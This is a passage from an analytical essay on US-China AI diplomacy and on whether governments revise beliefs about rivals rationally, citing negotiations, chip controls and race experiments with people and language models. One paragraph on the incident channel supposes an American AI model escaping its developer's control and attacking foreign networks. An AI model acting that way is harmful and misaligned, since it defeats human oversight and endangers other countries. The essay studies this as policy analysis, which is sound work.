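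This resembles the trap described earlier, in which each government remembers the other accelerating first. The cause was different because both governments could read the published rules but disagreed about whether the ownership rule was a new attack or a way to stop companies evading old restrictions.

The two governments also stopped the escalation within a month. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, each side suspended its new rule for a year. The deal is modest evidence that each government's decision to escalate depends at least partly on what the other does. However, it concerned trade restrictions, and either side could bring its rule back.

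### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials said afterwards they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials said they had objected sternly to American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

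Attending the meeting revealed little about either government's motives, because a security-seeking government would go to reduce the danger, and an expansionist one would go to learn what its rival feared and to appear responsible. The subjects each side chose to discuss revealed more about its grievances. An American official could conclude that Beijing wanted to use safety talks to get the chip controls lifted, and a Chinese official could conclude that Washington wanted to discuss safety while keeping its advantage in chips.

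In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted this position in its 2022 nuclear review, so the commitment was new mainly for China. American officials valued it partly because Beijing had suspended arms control talks four months earlier over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

The statement was still weak evidence of each side's aims. Most leaders of either type would want to keep this decision for themselves, and it provided no way to check what either military had built. But it was clearer than later agreements, because both governments published the commitment in nearly the same words and neither had to wonder what the other thought it had agreed to.

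### Two plans in July 2025

On 23 July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which begins by describing the United States as racing for "global dominance" in AI. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres, tighter enforcement of chip controls and exports of complete American AI systems to allies. It also called for research into how AI models work and how to control them, and for tests of whether the most advanced models threatened national security.

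The plan is good evidence that Washington intended to move quickly, but weaker evidence of why. An expansionist government would want dominance for its own sake, while a security-seeking one that expected China to race might want to win to protect itself. The plan's language is also weaker evidence of motive than it seems, because Trump had domestic reasons to promise victory and an expansionist government that planned ahead might have preferred to hide that aim.

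Three days later China's premier, Li Qiang, told a conference in Shanghai that AI risked becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He complained of a shortage of chips and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. Li was clearly referring to the United States, though he did not name it.

A security-seeking China might propose such a body to establish common rules, while an expansionist China might want one in its own city to gain influence over developing countries. The proposal set no limit on any Chinese laboratory, so Beijing gave up very little in either case. Washington was unimpressed, and in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

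Events a year later made the suspicious American reading easier to hold. At the same conference in July 2026, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators presented this as a sign that Beijing was gaining the upper hand in the global AI race. An American who saw the cooperation organisation as a competitive move could quote them in support, although commentators writing for a domestic audience may not have known why officials had proposed the organisation.

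### The Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. He and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May said they would build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity.

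Analysts in the two countries interpreted Trump's visit to China differently. Fudan University's AI governance centre in Shanghai (Fudan CGAIG, 2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argued that the visit had given China time and strategic space, and that Beijing, facing economic trouble at home, wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls.

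The CSIS reading may well be right, but it does not establish what Beijing wants. A security-seeking government with a weak economy and an expansionist government that was behind in chips would both try to gain time.

In July, after news that the two governments planned AI talks for September, Chinese commentators made the same argument about the United States. According to Asia Times, they believed the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared losing the race. They also expected Washington to tighten its controls further. If each side sees the other's willingness to talk as a sign of weakness, more talks will do little to raise trust. These were the views of analysts and the media, though, and officials may have been less dismissive.

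### The September agreement

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in the United States shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade mechanism, according to the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

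Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* on 25 September that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House announced one, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions.

| | American version | Chinese version |
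|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To discuss the risks and benefits of SI | To discuss the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence." Beijing's version did not use it. Either Chinese officials accepted the term in private and avoided it in public, or the White House overstated their agreement. The difference in names may be only a matter of taste, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general.

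The name could also affect what the agreement covers. A Chinese official who took the American term in its usual technical sense might think the channel does not cover a cyberattack by an ordinary model.

The dates differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese one. If no officials met by the end of November, each government could say the other had broken its word, unless they counted the leaders' own meeting as the exchange.

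Both types of government would probably sign this agreement. It commits neither side to slow down or accept inspections, and even a government that wanted to win would benefit from hearing about a dangerous accident abroad. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Stan reports that Kratsios warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Two days after Beijing confirmed the agreement, the Chinese foreign ministry said that it wanted to continue the dialogue and to have the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). So each government had a public reason to think that the other wanted the talks to produce an outcome it would not accept.

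Expert opinion was again divided. Before the summit, Harding's *Xi Comes to Washington* (2026), written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, argued that Americans should judge it by whether China made measurable progress on its earlier commitments. This is a sensible way to learn about a rival's aims, because keeping a promise is usually harder than making one. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, put more weight on the working groups and crisis channels. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he says they suggest an effort to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal relationship. The article also reports that the two countries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries.

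### What nobody has said about the incident channel

Neither government has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz adds that it is unclear what kinds of notification each side would send. As the Shenzhen summit approached, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said only that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models.

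These details determine what a government could learn from the channel. Suppose an American model escaped its developer's control and began attacking foreign networks. If the two sides had agreed that such an event required an alert within a day, and Beijing discovered the attack before hearing from Washington, the silence would be strong evidence of bad faith or incompetence. Without an agreed threshold, Beijing would learn much less, because Washington could reply that the event had not seemed serious enough to report.

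An alert could be informative even without a threshold. A government that reports its own accident exposes a weakness that its rival might exploit. An expansionist government would be more reluctant to take that risk, so the other side would probably learn more from the first embarrassing alert than from the agreement itself. It would learn less from a warning about an attack by a criminal group, because even an expansionist government would be willing to send one.

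It is also unclear whether the channel covers discoveries as well as accidents. When American companies found weaknesses in widely used encryption, nothing had gone wrong with a model in the ordinary sense, but the discovery mattered to Beijing's security at least as much as many accidents would.

A working line does not guarantee that anyone will answer. In August 2022, China cut off several military channels after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Beijing used silence to express displeasure both times. If it did the same during an AI incident, Washington might take the silence as an admission of guilt. Staff who already spoke regularly about minor matters would have a better chance of telling displeasure from guilt, which is a good argument for the regular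 contact that Kelly and colleagues recommend.

### Whether the November talks took place

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit, and discussed AI. It is unclear whether officials held a separate session of the new dialogue, because neither Bessent's account of the visit nor the Chinese report of the leaders' meeting mentions one.

The plans had been vague from the start. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The foreign ministry referred the question to the responsible department without naming it, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. On 10 November Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. ChinaTechNews reports that he wanted it to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and to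 include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release.

Accounts of this speech differed even on whether the two sides had agreed to establish the channel. In the English report, Bessent said that they had. *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), described the channel as something the American side hoped to build with China. The difference may just be loose paraphrase, but a reader of the Chinese report would have thought the matter was still open.

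By the American account, the main result of the Shenzhen meeting was a commitment on military AI. AsiaOne quotes Bessent describing it in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the other two might not. All three would allow an officer to approve a machine's plan after looking at it for only a few seconds.

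Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention this commitment or the incident channel. It reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said AI should always remain under human control. Beijing may have made the military commitment and chosen not to publicise it, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific promise. The nuclear statement of 2024 left no such doubt. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that, by Trump's account, the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it.

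The military commitment is weak evidence of aims, even if both leaders made it. Neither side can see how the other's commanders use AI, and a government of either type could sign such a commitment and keep its existing weapons programmes.

On Monday 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the chip controls. The same day, the Chinese foreign ministry was asked about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries, and replied that nobody should form closed and exclusive circles, according to *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经. At the Shenzhen summit that week, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi urged coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech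 disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the two leaders held hands and hugged briefly, but that the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

Bessent argued that the military commitment had nothing to do with the competition. Beijing need not accept that the two are separate. A government that wanted to stay ahead and avoid accidents would have done everything Washington did that week, but so would one that wanted to dominate without destroying itself.

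### Why the record supports opposite conclusions

An American official who distrusts China can point to its controls on rare earths, its drive for independence in chips, its search for partners in the developing world and its silence about the military commitment. A Chinese official who distrusts the United States can point to Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, Lutnick's remark about addiction, the promise of global dominance and the new chip controls that came three days before a friendly summit. More hopeful officials could cite the bargain of October 2025, the nuclear statement and the two governments' agreement by September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue, after a single round of AI talks in 2024.

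These moves are hard to interpret partly because most of them had several motives. The November 2026 controls may have been a response to Chinese progress, but they also followed spying allegations involving a former Nvidia chief executive, which had started a public disagreement between Bessent and Lutnick over how strict the controls should be. A Chinese analyst who treats the decision as deliberate American strategy may be overestimating how united Washington was.

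Frequent reversals make it even harder to infer a rival's aims from its moves. The United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later. An analyst could explain the reversal as a change of aims, a bargaining tactic or the result of lobbying by Nvidia, and each explanation leads to a different forecast. Anyone who had updated strongly on the restriction would have had to undo that update.

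Companies also make moves that their governments may not have ordered. Nvidia's redesigned chips kept American computing power flowing to China after Washington tried to stop it, so for a year the policy looked looser to Beijing than American officials had intended. In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip. Many Americans took this as deliberate defiance by Beijing, but outsiders could not tell whether the government or the company had chosen the date. The releases of DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Mythos raised the same question of whether a company or its government was behind the move. After Shenzhen, Bessent cited the use of "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead.

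Public statements are also a poor guide to what officials privately believe. In the same interview, Bessent said China was probably many years behind in chips. Both remarks may be sincere, since a country can have good models and poor chips. But he can also defend H200 sales more easily by calling Chinese chips backward, and the race by calling Chinese models dangerous.

The American intelligence agencies' public threat assessment of March 2025 is closer to a statement of official belief. The agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. Even this judgment does not establish China's type, because a security-seeking government that expected a race might also want to lead. In February 2023, China's foreign ministry published a long paper on American hegemony to persuade readers abroad. The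 paper is therefore better evidence of what Beijing wanted those readers to think about Washington than of what Chinese leaders themselves thought.

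## Whether governments revise beliefs as the models say

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter told a television interviewer that the invasion had changed his view of Soviet goals more than anything else the Soviets had done while he was in office. Carter had clearly changed his mind, but it is harder to say whether he did so in the way the models assume. The same is true of the American and Chinese officials who have had to interpret each other's moves since 2022.

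### What would count as Bayesian revision

Bayes' rule specifies how much new evidence should change a belief. Suppose Carter had put the probability that Moscow was security-seeking at 0.60. Suppose he also thought that a security-seeking Soviet Union would invade Afghanistan with probability 0.1 and an expansionist one with probability 0.5. After the invasion, he should have lowered his probability that Moscow was security-seeking to 0.23. Lowering it to 0.05 would have been an overreaction and lowering it to 0.50 an underreaction, but in all three cases Carter could truthfully have said that he had changed his mind.

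Leaders almost never write down the probabilities they assign, so researchers look for patterns that would break Bayes' rule whatever those probabilities were. Examples are trust that falls no matter what the rival does, a final belief that depends on the order in which independent pieces of evidence arrived, and a piece of evidence that is counted twice. Also, if analysts give many events a 70% chance, about 70% of those events should happen.

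A government can also change its policy without revising any belief about its rival. It may decide that falling behind would be more damaging than it had thought, or different people may win its internal debates. Joshua Kertzer, Tyler Jost and two others examined 2,685 foreign policy deliberations between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Confrontational decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the debate more, even after controlling for the president's own views. Washington might therefore appear to lose trust in Beijing even if no American official has changed their estimate of it.

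### How leaders and intelligence services read a rival

Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) used diplomatic history and psychological experiments to argue that decision-makers fit new information into the image they already have of another state. Jervis thought this was sometimes reasonable, since scientists also keep a well-supported theory after one awkward result, and an official who reconsidered everything after each telegram could not do the job. But he thought people often take an event as support for their view because it fits, without asking whether it fits the opposite view equally well. If it does, the likelihood ratio is 1, and they are treating the event as strong evidence when it should not change their belief at all.

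One of the best-known cases is John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. The political scientist Ole Holsti analysed Dulles's public statements about the Soviet Union and found that Dulles's general opinion of the country stayed bad even when he thought it was behaving less aggressively. Dulles attributed the better behaviour to Soviet weakness. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, he said he would rather have those men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

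Any one of these judgments could be right, since a weak expansionist state might well cut its army. But if Dulles would also have taken a larger Soviet army as a sign of hostility, he should have taken a smaller one as at least some evidence against hostility.

Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) examines which evidence leaders and intelligence services use to judge an adversary's intentions. She studied British assessments of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Carter's presidency and Reagan's second term. Using interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, she traced the reasons officials gave for their conclusions. She then compared those reasons with the predictions of different theories, including the theory that observers concentrate on costly actions.

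She found that leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their own impressions of the other side's leaders, and on evidence that fitted their expectations. Intelligence services concentrated on military capabilities, which they had the staff and methods to count. Under Reagan, American analysts focused on the Soviet arsenal, while the president gave much weight to his conversations with Mikhail Gorbachev. Carter's advisers disagreed about the same events. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, saw Soviet intervention in Africa as part of an expansionist plan, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were taking local opportunities.

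Officials cannot study everything, so selective attention can be consistent with Bayes' rule. They violate the rule if they give evidence more weight than it deserves because it is vivid or easy to measure. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who could be relied upon once he had given his word. Hitler would have tried to make that impression even if he intended to break his word, so the meeting should have changed Chamberlain's estimate of his reliability very little. Reagan's impression of Gorbachev proved much more accurate, but two cases cannot show how reliable such impressions are in general.

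If American and Chinese intelligence services behave like those Yarhi-Milo studied, they will mostly count each other's chips, data centres and models, which are good measures of capability but weak evidence of aims. Leaders may rely on their impressions from summits such as those in Beijing and Shenzhen. Neither group would then give much attention to concessions that require real sacrifice, even though these separate the two types better.

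### Who responds to a costly signal

In the signalling models, all observers draw the same conclusion from a concession that an expansionist government would not make. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) tested this assumption with two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Those who needed reassurance least were the most likely to update their beliefs, so the signals pushed Americans' views further apart. The paper attributes this to *motivated scepticism*, the tendency to accept information that fits one's broader beliefs and dismiss information that does not.

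Polarisation alone would not prove that anyone had reasoned badly. Suppose one American's trust in Iran starts at 0.60 and another's at 0.05, and both think the concession is three times as likely from a security-seeking Iran as from one that is not. Their trust rises to 0.82 and 0.14, so the gap grows from 0.55 to 0.68 even though both read the signal the same way. To show motivated scepticism, a study has to find that the sceptic assigned the concession a lower likelihood ratio because the news was unwelcome.

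Experienced politicians differ in a similar way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon ran a survey experiment with members of the Israeli Knesset, this time on signals that a state was willing to fight. Costly signals worked on average, but the politicians differed considerably in how credible they found these signals. Their general dispositions on foreign policy explained those differences better than their military or political experience did.

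Putting people in groups does not seem to solve the problem. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), a large experiment by Carly Wayne, Kertzer and two others, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did and then revised them less in response to new information. If group members had pooled separate knowledge, they could reasonably have been more confident and revised less, but that would not obviously explain their higher starting estimates. If committees of officials behave the same way, the first briefing on a new Chinese model could matter more than several later corrections.

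Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek studied the American and Chinese publics in a survey experiment published in 2024. They found evidence in both countries of security dilemma thinking, in which people fail to realise how their own country's defensive actions look to the other side. This thinking was especially pronounced among Chinese respondents. Asking people to take the other country's perspective changed the policies they preferred, often towards escalation.

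Sound reasoning could produce that result. Under the condition given earlier, restraint makes sense if trust (t) times the chance that a security-seeking rival would hold back (q) is at least two thirds. A respondent who starts with t at 0.8 and q at 0.9 gets 0.72 and favours restraint. Imagining how frightened the other country is might raise t to 0.9, because fear explains its past behaviour, but lower q to 0.7, because a frightened country is likely to accelerate. The product then falls to 0.63, and the respondent favours acceleration. The experiment does not show that people reasoned this way, but it is a reason to doubt that empathy alone would slow a race.

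### The dispute over past behaviour

If governments learn as they do in the models, a state's behavior in earlier crises should affect what others expect of it. International relations scholars have disputed for decades whether it does, mostly with regard to *resolve*, a state's willingness to stand firm. A reputation for restraint may work differently, but it raises the same question of whether observers judge a state by its past behavior.

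Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examined the crises over Morocco and Bosnia before the First World War. Mercer argued that observers explain behaviour they dislike by the other state's character and behaviour they like by its circumstances. They see an adversary that stands firm as resolute, but if it backs down, they conclude that it had no choice and expect it to stand firm next time. An adversary that has gained a reputation for resolve is therefore very unlikely to lose it by backing down.

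If Mercer's argument applies to AI, rivals would struggle to reassure each other. Washington would attribute Chinese acceleration to ambition and Chinese restraint to a shortage of chips, so Beijing could lower Washington's trust by speeding up but could not raise it by slowing down.

Daryl Press argues instead, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), that leaders judge a threat mainly by whether the other side has the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. He read the records of deliberations in the crises before the Second World War, the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis. Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass, yet American and British leaders took his threats more seriously as Soviet nuclear forces grew.

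Some evidence counts against Press's account. In August 1939, according to notes of the meeting, Hitler told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich, where Britain and France had given way a year earlier. But he also talked at length about how weak the two countries' forces were, which fits Press's account.

Alex Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo answered the sceptics in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They pointed out that a crisis begins only after a challenger decides to take the risk. If a reputation for firmness keeps most potential challengers away, crises will involve only those it did not deter. A historian who studies only crises will then find little talk of reputation, even if reputation prevented many other crises. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo instead used statistics on international disputes to examine which states were challenged. They found a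 close connection between past behaviour and later challenges, with states that had backed down more likely to face new ones.

This is a strong objection to drawing general conclusions from crisis deliberations. It leaves open whether challengers had inferred something about a state's character, because lasting weaknesses may both make a state back down and invite later challenges. Some survey evidence suggests that people do draw such inferences. In a study by Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo, ordinary citizens judging a state's resolve considered its past actions as well as its capabilities, stakes and signals.

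Press's findings are also compatible with Bayesian learning. The power shift problem applies here too, since a bluff by a weak Soviet Union was poor evidence of what a stronger one would do.

### When discounting the evidence is rational

A defender of the models can explain much of this without giving up Bayes' rule. A government with a low prior needs a lot of evidence before it trusts a rival, and governments that disagree about how each type behaves can keep disagreeing indefinitely. A government may also have good reason to doubt the source of a report.

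Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that Washington is security-seeking, and a source then reports that it is. Beijing also thinks there is an 80% chance that the source is reliable, meaning that its reports are right 90% of the time. Otherwise they are no better than a coin toss. Beijing should now put the chance that Washington is security-seeking at 34%, and it should lower its confidence in the source from 80% to 59%, because a reliable source would probably not have said something so surprising. If Beijing had started out 90% sure that Washington was security-seeking, the same report would have raised its confidence in the source to 87%. Two governments can therefore rationally disagree about whom to believe because they already disagree about Washington.

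The defence can also explain why bad news might change trust more than good news does. Suppose a security-seeking rival would commit a seriously hostile act in 1% of rounds and an expansionist one in 10%. One such act divides the odds that the rival is security-seeking by ten, while a round without one multiplies them by only 1.1, so an official is right to react very little to one quiet round. But ten quiet rounds should multiply the odds by 2.6, so trust should slowly rise. An observer who lost trust after every bad event but gained none over many quiet rounds would be violating Bayes' rule. Dulles may have come close to this, although his public statements may not have matched his private estimates.

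The cleanest way to test the defence is to give people the prior and let them see the evidence themselves. Yoder and Haynes did this in the laboratory version of Kydd's game mentioned earlier. They assigned each of 321 participants, mostly undergraduates, either "benign" payoffs like those of a stag hunt or "hostile" ones like those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each player knew the chance that the other was benign, which was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. After the first of two rounds, players saw each other's move, guessed the other's type for a 50-cent reward and stated how confident they were.

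Players updated in the right direction. When the first round's stakes were a fifth of the second's, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative first moves, so cooperation was weak evidence. When the first round's stakes were twice the second's, benign players made nearly 85% of those moves, and players' trust rose more after they saw cooperation. This gives some support to the theory of costly signals, because nobody had told the players how much weight to give a move.

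But many players were too pessimistic. Benign players defected in the first round 43% of the time when cooperating was the better choice. With high initial trust and first-round stakes 0.6 times those of the second round, the expected payoff was $0.91 for cooperating and $0.65 for defecting. The pessimists also learned less from the same evidence. When the other player cooperated, trust rose by an average of 0.19 among benign players who had defected and 0.25 among those who had cooperated. From a starting trust of 0.50, these changes would imply likelihood ratios of about 2.2 and 3.1.

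A Bayesian could still explain the difference, because a benign player who defects out of fear may assume that other benign players do the same, and would then find cooperation less informative. But this assumption served the defectors poorly. They guessed the other player's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the cooperators. Each session repeated the game between 24 and 43 times with new pairings, so players had plenty of opportunity to correct a bad theory, yet Yoder and Haynes found no meaningful change in behaviour over a session. Strong priors cannot explain this, because the experiment supplied the priors, and neither can doubts about a source, because the players saw the moves themselves.

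### People in an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a game much closer to the competition over AI. They recruited 471 people on Prolific, a website for online studies, and 340 finished. Each played a company racing one competitor. In every round, both simultaneously chose between Safe development, which moved a company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

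A player who chose Safe earned 1 unit if the competitor also chose Safe and 0.6 if the competitor chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 units against Safe and 2 against Unsafe. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners and tied players then risked a setback, in which they lost everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

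The table gives the expected total for a player who makes the same choice in every round, based on the expected length of nine rounds.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Both always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 5 | 109 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 5 | 49 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 5 | 12 | 7 |

When the maximum risk is 10%, always choosing Unsafe is better whatever the competitor does. At 60% and 90%, these four outcomes form a stag hunt. At 60%, a player choosing only between the two fixed strategies should be Safe if the competitor is at least 68% likely to be Safe. At 90%, that threshold falls to 3%, so raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% should have made Safe much more attractive.

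Changing the maximum made no detectable difference to how often players chose Unsafe. From the second round on, they chose it 64% of the time at a maximum of 10%, and 56% of the time at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered the comparison between the two higher levels as their main test, and they added the 10% treatment later. Players' attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

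One possible reason is that players could mix Safe and Unsafe choices. Against a competitor who always chose Safe, a player could win a nine-round race by choosing Unsafe just once, with only a small risk of losing the prize. The expected total from doing so was 103 units when the maximum risk was 60% and 99 when it was 90%, compared with 59 from always choosing Safe. The incentive to choose Unsafe once was therefore about equally strong in both treatments.

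The other findings come from exploratory analyses. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their competitor had done so. In the simplest analysis, the odds were about 2.3 times as high, which would raise a 45% chance to 65%. In the kind of statistical model that Fernández Domingos and Han had planned in advance, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high for players who had just chosen Safe themselves, and the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. That model accounts for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often throughout, so part of the 2.3 figure may reflect lasting differences between pairs.

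The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step further behind multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.3. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the analysis left out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated odds of choosing it again were instead higher for those further ahead.

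The design makes this hard to interpret, because the only way to get ahead is to choose Unsafe more often. A player who is one step ahead has chosen Unsafe two more times than the competitor, so the leaders include many people who were inclined towards Unsafe from the start. This could hide a real effect of falling behind. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against treating the associations as causal.

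### Beliefs or incentives

Even if falling behind did make players less cautious, that would not show that they had revised their beliefs about their competitor. Players saw both sides' previous choices, payoffs, accumulated risk and progress without error, and they knew that both faced the same payoffs. The experiment therefore had no misperception and no assigned expansionist type, and players were unsure only of what the other person would do next.

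Incentives alone could produce the effect. Suppose two players in different races both expect their competitor to choose Safe in what turns out to be the last round. One is half a step behind and would get a tie and half the prize by choosing Unsafe, but nothing by choosing Safe. The other is half a step ahead and will win either way, so choosing Unsafe would gain them 1.4 units but raise their chance of losing everything. The two should choose differently even though they hold the same belief.

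The response to a competitor's last move is more likely to involve beliefs, because the analysis already accounts for the gap between the players. A player who has just seen an Unsafe choice may expect another, but may also be retaliating, which requires no forecast. Fernández Domingos and Han asked about beliefs only after play, in an open question about whether participants had expected their competitor to choose Safe or Unsafe more often. A future experiment could separate the two explanations by asking for a forecast before each choice and giving one randomly chosen player a head start.

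If a government that has fallen behind speeds up because it now thinks worse of its rival, reassuring it may help. If it speeds up because it can no longer win by being cautious, reassurance would do little, and reducing the penalty for coming second would help more.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Several were small, cheap versions. The models raced against other AI players rather than people, and the study compared 60 records of play per model with 340 from the human experiment.

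| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not behave like the people. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice and measured how much it relied on each piece of information. The competitor's last move accounted for 48% of that reliance when the program predicted people and 7% when it predicted GPT-5.4-nano. The figure for Claude Sonnet 5 was 51%, although that model chose Unsafe far less often than people did.

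Such figures can be misleading. For Claude Opus 5, the competitor's last move accounted for 43%, which overstates how strongly the model responded to the other player. The model almost always chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Both players in a race behaved this way, so the competitor's last move mostly reflected the level of risk.

People's play also varied much more than any model's. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among the human participants, while GPT-5-nano's play fell almost entirely into three.

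Some models may be unable to follow the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model outside the seven, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. A model that cannot keep track of who is ahead cannot respond sensibly to falling behind, so its choices are not evidence of how it revises beliefs.

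### How far such players can stand in for governments

Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had given to both political elites and the public, and found that scholars had overstated the differences between the two groups. This weakens the usual objection to experiments on students, which is that leaders are more experienced. If students give too little weight to a cooperative move, some officials probably do too. But Yoder and Haynes allow that policymakers might be more rational than their participants, in which case their experiment would understate how well reassurance works.

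The players' task may matter more than who they are. A student in the Yoder and Haynes experiment tracks one unknown type for two rounds, with a known prior and accurate observations. An official in Washington has no agreed prior, sees only part of what Beijing does and has to persuade colleagues who disagree. The online race lasts longer, but a setback harms only the company that took the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. Its participants were also playing for a £2 prize, and 44% of them were South African. Such experiments can test whether people are able to apply the models' logic under good conditions, but they cannot be used to estimate realistically how often great powers misjudge each other.

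Tabletop games come closer to the conditions governments face. In Intelligence Rising, typically four teams play leading actors in the race for advanced AI, including governments such as those of China and the United States. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers concluded that technology firms usually end up racing each other, and that they emphasise safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI".

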